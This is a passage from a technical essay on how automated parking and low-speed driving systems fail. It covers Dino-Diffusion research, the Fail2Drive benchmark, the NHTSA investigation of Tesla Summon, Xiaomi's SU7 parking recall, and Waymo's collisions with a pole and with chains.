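
The first module, which handles perception, builds on DINOv2, a general vision network trained on 142 million images. Wu and colleagues kept DINOv2's weights fixed so that training on one sunny parking lot could not make it more specialised. They trained additional layers to turn its output into a top-down view that marks the target space and the occupied ones.

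In unfamiliar conditions, the perception network could mistake other spaces near the car for the one the user had chosen. It seemed to have learned the pattern of the expert manoeuvres, which always ended in the right space, and to give too little weight to the user's request. In some training rounds, Wu and colleagues therefore shifted the requested position at random and redrew the correct answer to match.

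**Planning.** The second module is a diffusion model, which learns to recover a path from random noise. Let τ₀ be a piece of an expert path, written as a series of positions and headings. Training mixes it with random noise ε:

τᵢ = √ᾱᵢ τ₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) ε.

As the step number i grows, ᾱᵢ shrinks towards zero and the path becomes closer to pure noise. The network receives the noisy path and the view from above, and learns to estimate the noise ε. To plan a manoeuvre, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until it has a usable path.

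Planning a whole stretch at once is meant to keep errors from accumulating. A network that copies an expert one control command at a time may steer slightly wrong and end up somewhere the expert never was. Its training is less relevant there, so its next command is likely to be worse. The network's own errors can therefore cause a distribution shift even in a parking lot it was trained on.

**Control.** The third module steers the car along the path with the Stanley controller, a standard formula that needs no training. In its basic form the steering angle is

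δ = θₑ + arctan(k eᵧ / v),

where θₑ is the error in the car's heading, eᵧ its sideways distance from the path, v its speed and k a constant. Suppose that the heading is off by 5 degrees and the car is 20 cm to one side, moving at 1 metre per second with k = 0.5. The formula gives 5 + 5.7 = 10.7 degrees. At half that speed it gives 16.3 degrees, because a slower car needs a sharper angle to get back to the path in the same time.

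The main baseline was CAA-Policy, an end-to-end parking network. Wu and colleagues trained it on the same data and built intermediate versions to find out which changes helped. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model parked in the right space.

| System | Original weather | Mild change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA-Policy | 86% | 39% | 32% |
| CAA-Policy with DINOv2, not frozen | 78% | 51% | 89% |
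| CAA-Policy with DINOv2, frozen | 84% | 86% | 78% |
| Dino-Diffusion, planner given image features and the marked map | 92% | 91% | 94% |
| Dino-Diffusion, planner given only the marked map | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the large change in weather, CAA-Policy's collision rate rose from 2% to 39%, and it ran out of time in 23% of attempts. The spaces were no tighter than before, so geometry cannot explain the worse results. Rain and low sun make images harder to interpret, but the other systems did much better with the same images. This is good evidence that distribution shift alone can severely degrade a parking policy.

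Putting a frozen DINOv2 into CAA-Policy raised its average success across the three conditions from 52% to 83%, with no extra parking scenes. This is evidence that parking models can improve without more parking data. DINOv2's broad training seems to have made up for the narrow set of manoeuvres.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The version with an unfrozen DINOv2 did far better in the large change than in the mild one, which is hard to explain as an effect of weather, and its results had a spread of up to 31 percentage points. The planner that received only the marked map had the perfect scores in the last row, but its average heading error when parking was around 0.9 degrees, against 0.22 degrees for the version that also received image features.

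Wu and colleagues also measured how much each network's internal features changed with the weather. The change was 70% smaller in DINOv2's output than in the baseline's, about 56% smaller in the view from above, and only 6% smaller in estimated depth. The features of two different networks may be on different scales, so the depth figures are the easiest to compare, and perception may have improved less than the 70% suggests. The effect of the shifted targets is harder to judge because the evidence is an example run with no separate success rate.

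For the hardest test, Wu and colleagues took thousands of photographs of a real parking lot and built a virtual copy with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Dino-Diffusion had succeeded in over 90% of attempts in new weather, but without retraining it parked successfully only sometimes in this lot. Wu and colleagues gave no success rate and described failures as common, often because of errors in the marked map or unfamiliar layouts.

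### Road models in unfamiliar situations

None of these parking experiments tested a road-trained model in a parking lot. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is closer in one respect, because it tests models trained to drive on roads. It introduces 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one adds something new, while the other has either a kind of situation familiar from training or no special situation. The shape of the road therefore can't explain the difference in results.

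All 17 new scenario types take place on roads. One is named "BadParking", but it features a parked car sticking out into the lane at an unusual angle.

Seven learned driving models had success rates that were 22.8% lower, on average, on the unfamiliar routes. Several of the worst results came from situations that a driver might expect in a parking lot:

- **A completely blocked road.** Trucks, vans or hay bales filled the whole width, and the car had to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0, which gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator, lost 69.5% of its combined score for driving and success. Another model, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle in the way and still planned to continue at full speed.
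- **People walking in the lane.** SimLingo, a model that combines vision and language, collided in 87% of runs. It slowed down, but often described a car or cyclist that was not there.
- **Unfamiliar obstacles.** The four models that did best on familiar routes scored between 11 and 23 out of 100. In one case the obstacle was plain in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model did not mark it as an object.

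PlanT 2.0's result was a planning error rather than a failure to detect objects, since the simulator gave it the position of every object. Its training had included obstacles it could drive around, but none that required it to wait. At a construction site, the same model went from a perfect score to zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes when cones were present, but not to avoid occupied space.

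This helps explain how a road-trained model might fail in a parking lot, where obstacles come in many forms and seldom have cones around them. But the four best models lost an average of just 7.2% when the new situation only required the car to slow or stop for something ahead, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The tests used research models in a simulator. The benchmark's rules also forbid training on the new scenarios, so the results do not show how much extra data would have helped.

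A result from BDD100K, on real images, is more encouraging. Yu and colleagues trained a network to mark the car's own path and neighbouring lanes, and found that it extended the drivable area sensibly into ground without lane markings. Their examples suggest that a network trained mostly on marked roads can still work where there are no markings, though they did not score unmarked ground separately.

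### Telling unfamiliar places from hard ones

Parking lots may be hard for any model, so a fair test of a road-trained model there would compare it with one trained on the same number of parking images. The difference in their performance would be a rough measure of how much the lack of parking data hurt the road-trained model.

Yu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for object detection, but with time of day instead of parking. They trained one detector on 30,000 daytime images and another on 30,000 images from night, dawn and dusk. The daytime detector had an average precision of 30.6 out of 100 in daylight and 23.6 at other times. The other detector scored 25.3 on the same darker images, so training on darker images recovered only 1.7 of the 7.0 points lost. The rest of the drop is presumably because objects are harder to detect in the dark.

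Even on images from outside the city, a detector trained on city streets scored higher (26.5) than one trained on non-city images (24.3). This may be because city images contain more objects to learn from.

Parking lots could resemble either case, or neither. BDD100K has only 536 images of parking lots, too few to test this with the same method, which needed 30,000 training images for each detector.

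## Tesla Summon collisions in parking lots

Tesla owners have for years used a feature called Summon in real parking lots. The user holds down a button in a phone app, and the empty car drives to the user or to a chosen point on a map. According to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter to NHTSA, the current version is Level 2 driver assistance. The person holding the phone is therefore the supervising driver, even from the far end of the lot.

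Tesla recommended an earlier version, Smart Summon, to people with a fussy child or an overflowing shopping cart, but its release notes told them to monitor the car at all times. Axios' *Tesla's mixed messages on "Smart Summon" confuse the public* (2019) criticised this mixed message. The replacement, Actually Smart Summon, came out on 2 September 2024 after years of delays, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's New 'Actual Smart Summon' Can Come To You*. It drives at up to 6 mph (about 10 km/h), according to an InsideEVs report on a tester's video. A simpler mode, Dumb Summon, only moves the car straight forward or back.

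*Summon*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, comes close to defining an operational design domain. Tesla intends the feature only for parking lots and driveways on private property, in "familiar and predictable" surroundings, and disables Actually Smart Summon on public roads. The ground should be paved and no steeper than 20%. The user's phone should be within 85 metres of the car. Beyond that, the car slows to 3 mph, and beyond 105 metres the session ends. A session can cover at most 475 metres and last at most seven and a half minutes. When Summon hits something in an ordinary parking lot, it has usually failed in the conditions Tesla designed it for.

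### What the cars hit

NHTSA opened investigation PE24033 on 6 January 2025. It covered about 2.585 million Teslas from model years 2016 to 2025 with the Full Self-Driving package, which includes Summon. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening summary, lists 16 incidents. Four involved Actually Smart Summon, and in all four the car failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle. The other 12 were owners' complaints about the older Smart Summon, where users also had little time to react.

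By the time NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026, the count had risen to 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. Tesla reported 142 of them. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), nobody was hurt, no airbag went off and no car needed towing. The cars most often hit parking gates, vehicles parked alongside and short bollards. NHTSA did not publish a count for each type of object or explain what happened in the 62 incidents it did not class as crashes.

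### Leaving the parking space

Most of the collisions happened early in a session, when the car is usually still in its parking space and has the least room of the whole trip.

Suppose the car from the Urban Challenge example, with a wheelbase of 2.9 m and a steering limit of 35 degrees, reverses out of its space at full lock. Its front swings in the opposite direction to its rear. By the time the rear axle has rolled back 72 cm, the car has turned by 10 degrees and its outer front corner has moved 58 cm sideways, enough to hit a car parked half a metre away. A good planner would back out straight before turning, but it needs the distance to the next car to do this.

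Tesla's cameras have blind spots near the front fenders (the panels over the front wheels), where the car's corner swings out in a turn. Tesla warns that the car cannot detect obstacles in these areas, or objects that are very narrow or hang from a ceiling, and that it may not stop for very low objects such as some kerbs. The cameras could completely miss a short bollard beside a front wheel. Many cars once had ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances by echo, but Not a Tesla App, a news site for owners, reported that new Model 3 and Model Y cars have come without them since October 2022.

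Software that remembers earlier images can cover a blind spot better in a moving car than in one that has been parked for two hours. Another car may have parked alongside since then, and the software may have no recent image of the blind spot from another angle. NHTSA did not say whether this contributed to the collisions, but it would fit their timing.

These explanations concern geometry and sensors. They would apply even to a system trained on nothing but parking lots.

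### Supervision by phone

A Summon user watches live video from some of the car's cameras and stops the car by letting go of a button, while a driver in the seat can look over a shoulder and keep a foot above the brake. NHTSA found that incidents happened when users did not have a complete 360-degree view in the app, which made it hard to judge whether the car was about to hit something.

Tesla warns of a slight delay between the user releasing the Summon button and the car stopping, depending on the connection, but gives no figure. Suppose the user takes 1.2 seconds to notice a problem and react, and the signal takes another 0.3 seconds. A car reversing at 1 metre per second would travel 1.5 metres before it began to brake, and about 10 centimetres more before it stopped. At 6 mph, the total would be about 4.7 metres. If a parked car were half a metre away, a user who waited for the car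 to make a mistake would react too late to prevent a collision. The user would have to predict the mistake, with a worse view than the car's software has.

Watching the car directly helps little at long range. From 85 metres, a half-metre gap looks narrower than the full moon, and other parked cars may hide it. Tesla's older manual, *Smart Summon*, set a limit of 65 metres and required the user to keep a clear line of sight. The newer manual still lists a clear line of sight on its checklist, but elsewhere Tesla only recommends it. The British-English edition of Tesla's *Summon* requires the phone to be within 6 metres and limits each trip to 20 metres. At that range, a user can walk beside the car and look at the gap.

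Tesla tells owners to monitor the car and be ready to stop it, but NHTSA began by considering faults in the system as well as user error. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), the alleged defect could be a failure to detect or respond to the surroundings, a user's lack of awareness or reaction time, or a delay in the app. The agency asked Tesla how many seconds before or after each impact the user had released the button. Those answers would help to separate inattentive users from users who had no chance to stop the car, but NHTSA did not include them in its closing summary.

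In two crashes on snowy lots, snow had partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, and Summon did not detect the blockage. Each car drove through the lot and hit an unoccupied parked vehicle. The app showed the obstructed camera, but neither user stopped the car. In another crash, at a garage exit, the car did not yield to a gate arm across the lane, and the user did not stop it. A user can notice a blocked camera or a lowered gate before the last second, so users seem to have played a larger part in these three crashes than in a scrape as the car leaves a space.

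### Crashes per mile

NHTSA closed the investigation because the incidents were rare and minor. It wrote that "a fraction of 1%" of "millions" of sessions had led to an incident. The 159 reported incidents were rarer than that phrase suggests, since they would be about 0.008% of even 2 million sessions.

A session may cover only the length of a few parked cars, though, so a tiny rate per session can still be a high rate per mile. Calculating the rate per mile requires the total distance, which Tesla gave NHTSA. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (28 March 2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep that distance confidential, along with the number and length of sessions.

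The figures below therefore rest on assumptions about the number of sessions and their average length. The formula is

distance per crash = sessions × average length / reported crashes.

If there were 2 million sessions of 50 metres each, the cars would have driven 100,000 km, or about 62,000 miles. With 97 reported crashes, that would be one per 640 miles. With 10 million sessions of the same length, it would be one per 3,200 miles.

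| Assumed average session | Miles per reported crash, 2 million sessions | Miles per reported crash, 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 320 | 1,600 |
| 50 m | 640 | 3,200 |
| 100 m | 1,280 | 6,400 |

One crash per 640 miles would be terrible on a highway, but Summon is used only in places where scrapes are common. A person who makes 1,000 trips a year and drives 50 metres through a parking lot at each end covers 62 miles of parking lots a year. At one crash per 640 miles, this person would hit something about once every ten years, and at one per 3,200 miles, about once every 50. Many careful drivers have had a parking scrape more recently than that. A fair comparison would need the human rate of minor parking scrapes, which is hard to measure because people seldom report them.

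Owners probably leave many Summon scrapes unreported too. NHTSA relied on complaints to Tesla and to the agency, and an owner with a scuffed bumper may not file either. Tesla had also reported no Summon crashes under the federal crash-reporting order, which covers publicly accessible roads. If owners reported one crash in five, the 640 miles would fall to about 130. Some of the 97 crashes may involve the older Smart Summon, but excluding those would have a smaller effect. Without 12 of them, the figure would rise to about 730 miles.

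The evidence that these crashes are minor is more convincing than the evidence that they are rare. A car at 6 mph has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. The tester whose video InsideEVs described also found the car strongly biased towards protecting pedestrians. Still, 97 crashes without an injury do not rule out a modest risk of injury. If each crash had an independent 3% chance of injuring someone, there would be about a 1 in 19 chance of no injuries in 97 crashes.

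Failures to detect blocked cameras have had worse results on roads. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026) contrasts the Summon case with a separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog and other poor visibility, which involves nine crashes and one death. NHTSA had moved that investigation to the stage that usually comes before a recall. It closed the Summon case without a recall, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect.

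### Six software updates

Tesla sent owners six relevant software updates while the investigation was open. NHTSA published Tesla's list of them, with a reason for each.

| Available to owners in 2025 | Update | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 578998 | Turned off an extra blocked-camera detector indoors, in tunnels and near closed garage doors |
| 15 January | 579185 | Same description as 578998 |
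| 20 January | 578752 | Made Summon's front-camera visibility checks stricter |
| 30 January | 580322 | Same description as 578752 |
| 6 February | 578839 | Introduced a more detailed occupancy network |
| 11 September | 580514 | Let the car respond to occupied space labelled as a gate |

NHTSA's closing summary dates the last update to 20 November, which in Tesla's list is the day it went into newly built cars.

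The summary describes the first two updates as improvements to camera blockage detection. That is true in a roundabout way, because Tesla made them by switching a detector off in certain scenes. Tesla explained that its other methods had better precision and recall there. For a blocked-camera detector, precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real blockages that it catches:

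precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed blockages. A plain garage door filling the picture may look much like a covered lens, so the extra detector was probably raising false alarms. Turning it off there would not have helped on the two snowy lots.

Tesla responded more directly to the snow crashes with stricter visibility checks, meant to catch more cameras blocked by snow or condensation. Suppose 100 sessions begin with a blocked camera. A detector that catches 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms has a precision and a recall of 80%. A stricter setting might catch 95 and raise 60 false alarms, which lifts recall to 95% but lowers precision to 61%. That seems a good trade for Summon, since after a false alarm the owner has to walk across the lot to the car, while a missed blockage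 may lead to a damaged bumper.

Four of the six updates concerned blocked cameras, which NHTSA linked to two crashes. Based on Tesla's descriptions, none of the updates changed the view in the app or shortened the delay after the user lets go of the button. No update dealt specifically with bollards or neighbouring cars, though the new occupancy network may have helped with both.

### From occupied space to gates

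Tesla had been using occupancy networks since at least 2022, when its head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, presented one at a computer vision conference. The older method used a fixed box for each class of object (42HOW, 2022). Teslarati reported that in late 2023 Elluswamy announced a version with much higher resolution for tight parking manoeuvres. Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Smart Summon Patent Describes How It Works* summarises a patent in which a neural network finds the drivable space and produces an occupancy grid for Summon.

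Tesla called the network in the February 2025 update "SDF 11.7". It did not spell out the abbreviation, but SDF commonly stands for signed distance field, and Tesla Mag described a Tesla patent that predicts signed distances for occupied volumes. A signed distance field gives every point p a number d(p), the distance to the nearest surface, positive outside an object and negative inside it. The planner can then require

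d(p) > m for every point p on the car's body,

where m is a safety margin.

This could help with thin objects such as gate arms, which fill only a small part of a cell. A network that estimates distance can locate the arm much more precisely than the cell's size would allow, for example by estimating that the centre of a 40 cm cell is 12 cm from a surface. The network still has to detect the arm in the camera images first.

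Tesla said the new network was better in general, most noticeably with "dynamic gates", meaning gates that move. This suggests that the earlier network often missed gate arms or misplaced them, which would be a perception error.

Seven months later, Tesla added labels from a separate object detection network so that the car could take account of occupied space identified as a gate. Occupancy networks detect occupied space without identifying the objects in it. Tesla may have added the labels because the improved occupancy network still missed some gate arms and the second network caught them, or because the car had detected the arms but its controls had not responded properly. Tesla's description of the update, "Enable control for occupancy detected with 'gate' semantics", fits the second explanation better, which would make the remaining fault partly a planning error.

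Labeling an obstacle helps the planner in any case, because it should usually wait at a lowered gate but find another way if a wall blocks the lane. PlanT 2.0 had a similar difficulty with fully blocked roads in simulation.

It is much harder to tell whether Tesla had trained Summon on too few parking scenes. NHTSA sent Tesla ten requests covering crashes, tests, design limits and causes, but did not ask what scenes the networks had been trained on. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (25 April 2025), Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep the company's design, testing and validation methods confidential. The new occupancy network may have improved on gates because it had more of them in its training data, a finer resolution or a different design. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence that Summon had been trained on too few gates, and it is not evidence about other parking scenes.

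### Xiaomi's parking failures in November 2024

A parking system can also fail suddenly in a place it has handled many times. Overnight on 14–15 November 2024, the automatic parking function of Xiaomi SU7 electric cars malfunctioned across China. About 70 cars hit pillars and other obstacles, according to Asia Business Daily's *Xiaomi's First Electric Cars, Over 70 Damaged in Succession*. One owner in Beijing told Xiao (2024, *Xiaomi SU7 Owners Report Parking System Bug*) that he had used the function in the same parking spot more than a hundred times before it caused a collision that night. The repair cost 12,000 yuan (about $1,655), which Xiaomi refunded.

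On 24 January 2025 Xiaomi announced a recall of 30,931 standard SU7s. It had received 255 complaints by then (McDee, 2025, *Xiaomi announces first SU7 recall over parking assist glitch*). Chinese officials said a software problem could disrupt timing synchronisation and make the cars worse at detecting stationary obstacles (Shen, 2025, *Xiaomi Automobile recalls 31,000 SU7s for first time*). Xiaomi traced the fault to an occasional timing synchronisation failure in its cloud service (CarNewsChina, 2025, *Xiaomi recalls over 30,000 SU7 sedans due to faulty smart parking system*).

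A timing fault could lead to a collision if the software relies on an old measurement. Suppose a car reversing at 1 metre per second measures a pillar 1 metre behind it. If the software treats that measurement as current half a second later, it still places the pillar 1 metre away when the real distance is 50 centimetres. The details of Xiaomi's fault may have been different. For example, the software may have discarded measurements with the wrong time.

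The cluster of failures on one night is good evidence that a gap in training was not the cause. The pillars had not changed, and a shortage of parking scenes in the training data would not make cars across China fail within hours of one another, at least one of them in a familiar spot. Without the dates, each crash would have looked like an ordinary failure to detect a pillar.

Xiaomi first took measures through the cloud service and then added backup protections to the parking software. It sent the final fix to the cars over the air, as Tesla had done, but registered it as a recall. Monika reports in *Xiaomi EV recalls over 30,000 SU7 EVs via OTA update* that the company said it followed the recall procedure for transparency and compliance, although no parts needed replacing.

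## The Waymo collision with a pole in a Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove north along an alley in downtown Phoenix to pick up a passenger. As it pulled over, it hit a wooden utility pole on the right side at 8 mph (about 13 km/h). Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), filed under NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting, lists the time as 11:47 a.m. and the weather as clear. Nobody was hurt, but the car had to be towed. The waiting passenger heard the crash, according to 12News' *Waymo vehicle involved in Phoenix crash*.

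Wooden poles stood at road level on both sides of the alley, with no kerb in front of them. Yellow lines along each side marked the path for vehicles (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). A utility pole is much easier to detect than a chain, and it doesn't move, so the car didn't have to predict its motion. At 8 mph, firm braking would have stopped the car in about 1.3 metres. Waymo told NHTSA that the car was within its operational design domain.

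### The four conditions in the recall

Waymo recalled the driving software and maps of all 672 of its driverless cars in June, under NHTSA's recall number 24E-049. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between the pole and the drivable surface.
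- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

Waymo defined neither of the quoted terms. py123d's *Road Edge*, a documentation page for a software library that follows Waymo's public map format, defines a road edge as a physical boundary of the road. A kerb is one example. In the planner's check from the first section, a hard edge would mark the limit of D, the surface where the wheels may go. The damage score presumably estimates how much harm the car would do by hitting the object.

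On most streets, the kerb alone is enough to prevent the collision. Poles stand behind it, the map marks the road's edge there, and a car pulling over stops alongside. A pole's damage score makes no difference because the car can't drive behind the kerb. Valdes-Dapena (2024) explained in *Waymo recalls driverless cars* that an alley's road surface may run from the buildings on one side to those on the other. The poles then stand on the road surface itself. A car that keeps to the middle will still miss them, but one that pulls over could hit a pole unless something, such as a van parked beside the pole, keeps the car away.

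This could also explain why nobody caught the problem sooner. The recall covers equipment dating back to March 2022. If the score was wrong from the start, the fault may have gone unnoticed for two years because kerbs kept Waymo's cars away from poles.

### Why a car would score damage at all

A driving system has a reason to treat some objects as all right to hit. A car that avoids everything will brake hard for a plastic bag, and the driver behind may not expect it. In a patent that Waymo owns, Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2019) described a way to tell harmless objects from damaging ones. The patent shows one design that Waymo considered, but the cars in Phoenix may have used another.

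In this design, the software first sets aside vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which the car must never drive over. It also sets aside objects that are already on the map and objects about as tall as the bumper or taller. A trained classifier then estimates how likely it is that the car can safely drive over each remaining object in its path. The threshold is deliberately strict, and in one example the classifier must be at least 90% confident that an object is safe to drive over before the car does so.

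A utility pole would never reach this classifier, because the pole is far taller than a bumper. So either the 2024 software had no such height check, the check failed to exclude the pole, or a different process produced the damage score.

Scoring damage is also harder than measuring shape. Suppose that a car of mass M, moving at speed v, hits a stationary object of mass m and pushes it along. The car's speed changes by

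Δv = v × m / (M + m).

Hitting a 5 kg cardboard tube slows a 2,200 kg car travelling at 3.6 metres per second (8 mph) by less than one centimetre per second. A pole fixed in the ground acts as if its mass were enormous, so the car loses all 3.6 metres per second at once. The tube and the pole could have the same height and width, so to score them correctly, the software has to recognise what they are or work out that the pole is anchored.

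### Choosing where to pull over

A taxi pulls over at both ends of every ride, often where there is no marked bay. Another Waymo patent, *Pullover maneuvers for autonomous vehicles* (2023), sets out one way to do it:

1. The car looks for places to stop near the passenger, either on its map or by measuring gaps with its sensors.
2. It gives each place a cost, which depends on the distance to the passenger, the inconvenience to other road users, the direction the car will face for its next trip, and how far it can move over to the side.
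3. For each place, it works out where it would have to start moving sideways.
4. It discards any place where it could not brake comfortably before that point.

At 20 mph, with a braking limit of 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 20 metres to stop, so it would reject a spot if it had to start moving sideways 15 metres ahead.

Many planners also score possible collisions, usually by risk, which combines the probability of a collision with its severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that if severity is the same for every collision, only the probability is left to compute. Such a planner would treat a bag and a pole alike. *RACP* (2024) instead scores severity from 0 for a harmless collision to 1 for the worst. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds a penalty to the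 planner's map at each obstacle, with a larger penalty for a person than for a car. If the penalty for a pole is close to zero, the path with the lowest total penalty may go straight through the pole.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that a planner calculates

total cost = path cost + 1,000 × p × s,

where p is the probability of contact and s is the damage score, from 0 to 1. The passenger is waiting next to a pole, and the car can stop in three places.

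| Where the car stops | Path cost | p | Total if s = 0.8 | Total if s = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the side, where the pole stands | 4 | 0.9 | 724 | **8.5** |
| At the side, 15 m past the pole | 10 | 0.01 | **18** | 10.1 |
| In the middle of the alley | 20 | 0.001 | 20.8 | 20.0 |

With the low damage score, the planner selects the path into the pole, even though it estimates a 90% chance of contact. A sensible score would make the car drive past the pole, and the passenger would walk 15 metres.

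The same calculation can include the other conditions in the recall. A hard road edge would remove the top row from the table, whatever the damage score. If there were no such edge but a rubbish bin with a damage score of 0.1 stood against the pole, the bin would add 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90 to the top row, so the car would go past both the bin and the pole.

The score has to be very wrong to cause the collision. The planner chooses the top row only if s is below about 0.007, so even with a score of 0.01, eighty times too low, the car would have avoided the pole. The exact threshold depends on the invented weights, but a planner with any reasonable weights should tolerate a modest error. It seems more likely that the real score was close to zero, or that the software ignored every object below some cutoff. Waymo's mention of objects that the car "would react to and avoid" suggests a cutoff,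 because it implies that the car would not react to some objects.

In either case the planner may have worked as designed. Waymo attributed the score to its perception system, so this was a perception error, though an unusual one because the car probably detected the pole but got one of its properties wrong.

### Whether the map was wrong

Waymo called the problem "a mapping and software issue" in a statement to Wessling, and it changed both the map and the software. In the recall report, Waymo said the map work ensured that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles by including a hard road edge between each pole and the drivable surface. This suggests that the alley's map had not met Waymo's own specifications, unless Waymo wrote them after the crash.

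Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety researcher, argues that there was no mapping error. The map showed the alley as drivable, and it was, apart from occasional poles. He considers the new map edges only a workaround. In his view, the real fault was that the software treated hitting a utility pole as acceptable, which would be a problem with utility poles anywhere.

Koopman speculates that the software correctly recognised the pole as a utility pole, then looked up a setting for that type of object which wrongly marked it as all right to hit. He presents this as the simplest of several possibilities. Waymo disclosed the low score, but not whether the software had recognised the pole or where the score came from, and it reported no cause. Waymo describes the problem a little more broadly than Koopman does. The recall covers "pole or pole-like permanent objects", and a spokesperson told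 TechCrunch that the cars had trouble with "narrow, permanent objects" on the road. That wording would fit a score based partly on shape at least as well as one wrong setting for utility poles, although companies also tend to word recalls broadly.

He seems right about which fault was more serious. A map edge protects a car only from poles Waymo has surveyed, while a correct damage score also works for a post somebody put up last week. If a road edge is supposed to be a physical boundary, drawing one across flat asphalt in front of a pole looks like a workaround.

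The map also seems to have played a part. Waymo (2020) compared its cars to a driver who knows a road well, with the map supplying the road's permanent features and the sensors "focusing more on moving objects". A utility pole is a permanent feature, so a map that leaves it inside the drivable surface omits information the car relies on, even if every line on the map is accurate. NHTSA (2024) filed the recall under self-driving software, but described the recalled equipment as including both the software and the map.

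A shortage of poles in Waymo's training data probably didn't cause the collision. Streets are full of poles, and Waymo's public research dataset, a fraction of what the company trains on, labels them in both camera images and lidar data. Poles in the middle of drivable ground are much rarer. That could matter if Waymo trained its damage scores as Ferguson and colleagues proposed, by recording whether vehicles drove over an object or went around it. Vehicles passing a pole behind a kerb do neither, because they stay in their lane. This would be a case of street data failing in an alley, but nothing Waymo has published confirms it.

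### The repair and what testing missed

Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the crash. It installed new software on all 672 cars between 29 May and 3 June, and by 6 June every car was using the new map. Wessling reported that engineers did the work at the depot where the cars return for maintenance. Since Waymo owned all the cars, it had no customers to notify. It had nearly finished the repair when its safety board decided on 5 June that the problem required a recall. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation of Waymo's driving eight days before the crash.

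The software update was supposed to improve the cars' response to poles and similar permanent objects. Waymo did not publish the old or new damage scores or say whether it had retrained a network, corrected a setting or added a rule.

Koopman suspects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without difficulty, and he concludes that developers have to test every mode of operation, including how a trip ends. Since the fault required all four conditions, ordinary tests could easily have missed it. A car driving straight down the alley would pass because no pole is in its path. A car pulling over on a street with a kerb, or in an alley beside a parked van, would also pass. Repeating these tests would not expose the problem, which appears only when a car pulls over next to a lone pole on ground where the map has no edge.

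Waymo had already considered pull-overs in general. In 2021 it applied for a patent on assessing them, *Evaluating pullovers for autonomous vehicles* (Gutlansky, Vora and colleagues, 2024), which was granted seven weeks before the crash. But it seems to have missed the combination of a pull-over, an alley and a utility pole. Developers can't drive every combination of manoeuvre, place and object, but they can check some parts without driving. For example, it would take little effort to test each new version of the software against a list of things that must never get a low damage score, and utility poles would be near the top of that list.

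Waymo's cars still occasionally hit poles. In June 2026, one stopped partly inside a parking space in a Phoenix lot to let a passenger out, then reversed further into the space and hit a pole at 1 mph, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). At that speed, a car needs about two centimetres to stop once it brakes. Waymo gave no cause, but the collision may have been due to poor sensor coverage behind the car, which would be unrelated to damage scores.

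## Waymo collisions with gates and chains

Waymo's cars have had more trouble with barriers that are thin or that move than with thick, permanent objects like the utility pole in Phoenix. Between December 2022 and December 2024, the cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times, without injuring anyone. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars over these collisions, although it had finished updating the cars months earlier. Cars with the new software still occasionally hit a chain or a gate, and one drove into a pair of barrier arms in June 2026.

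### Why a chain is easy to miss

A lidar measures distance only where its pulses land. If it sends out pulses 0.2 degrees apart, both vertically and horizontally, they land 7 cm apart at 20 metres. At that distance, the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall reflects about 550 pulses in each sweep. A chain 2 cm thick across an entrance 5 m wide reflects about 20, or fewer if some go through the links. If the chain hangs level, it may fall between two rows of pulses and reflect none. In a camera image with 33 pixels per degree, the chain is about two pixels thick at the same distance, and many networks shrink the image eightfold or more before detecting objects.

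These numbers improve quickly as the car gets closer. At 5 metres, the same chain reflects more than 300 pulses, and a car travelling at 8 mph can still stop comfortably if it detects the chain. Waymo's cars were travelling at 8 mph or less in all six 2025 chain collisions covered here, so a shortage of laser returns probably doesn't fully explain them.

Another difficulty is the open ground behind the chain. Most pulses pass above or below the chain and land on that ground, and software may treat each of them as evidence that the way is clear. One simple kind of occupancy grid scores a cell by

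L = 0.85h − 0.4m, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)),

where h is the number of pulses that hit something in the cell, m is the number that pass through it, and p is the resulting probability that the cell is occupied. The two weights are only examples. With the 40 cm cells from the first section, one pulse out of 20 hits the chain and the other 19 pass. That gives L = −6.75 and a probability of about 0.1%. Driving closer makes this worse, because more pulses cross the cell and still only one in 20 hits the chain.

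With cells 5 cm high, the chain fills two fifths of a cell's height, so 8 out of 20 pulses hit it. L is then 2.0, and the probability rises to 88%. But the grid needs 512 times as many cells to cover the same volume.

A trained occupancy network can depart from this formula and learn that a thin line of returns at bumper height matters more than the empty space around it, if its training data includes enough labelled chains. The returns also have to reach the network, and a filter that removes the scattered mid-air points caused by rain, dust and exhaust may remove part of a chain too.

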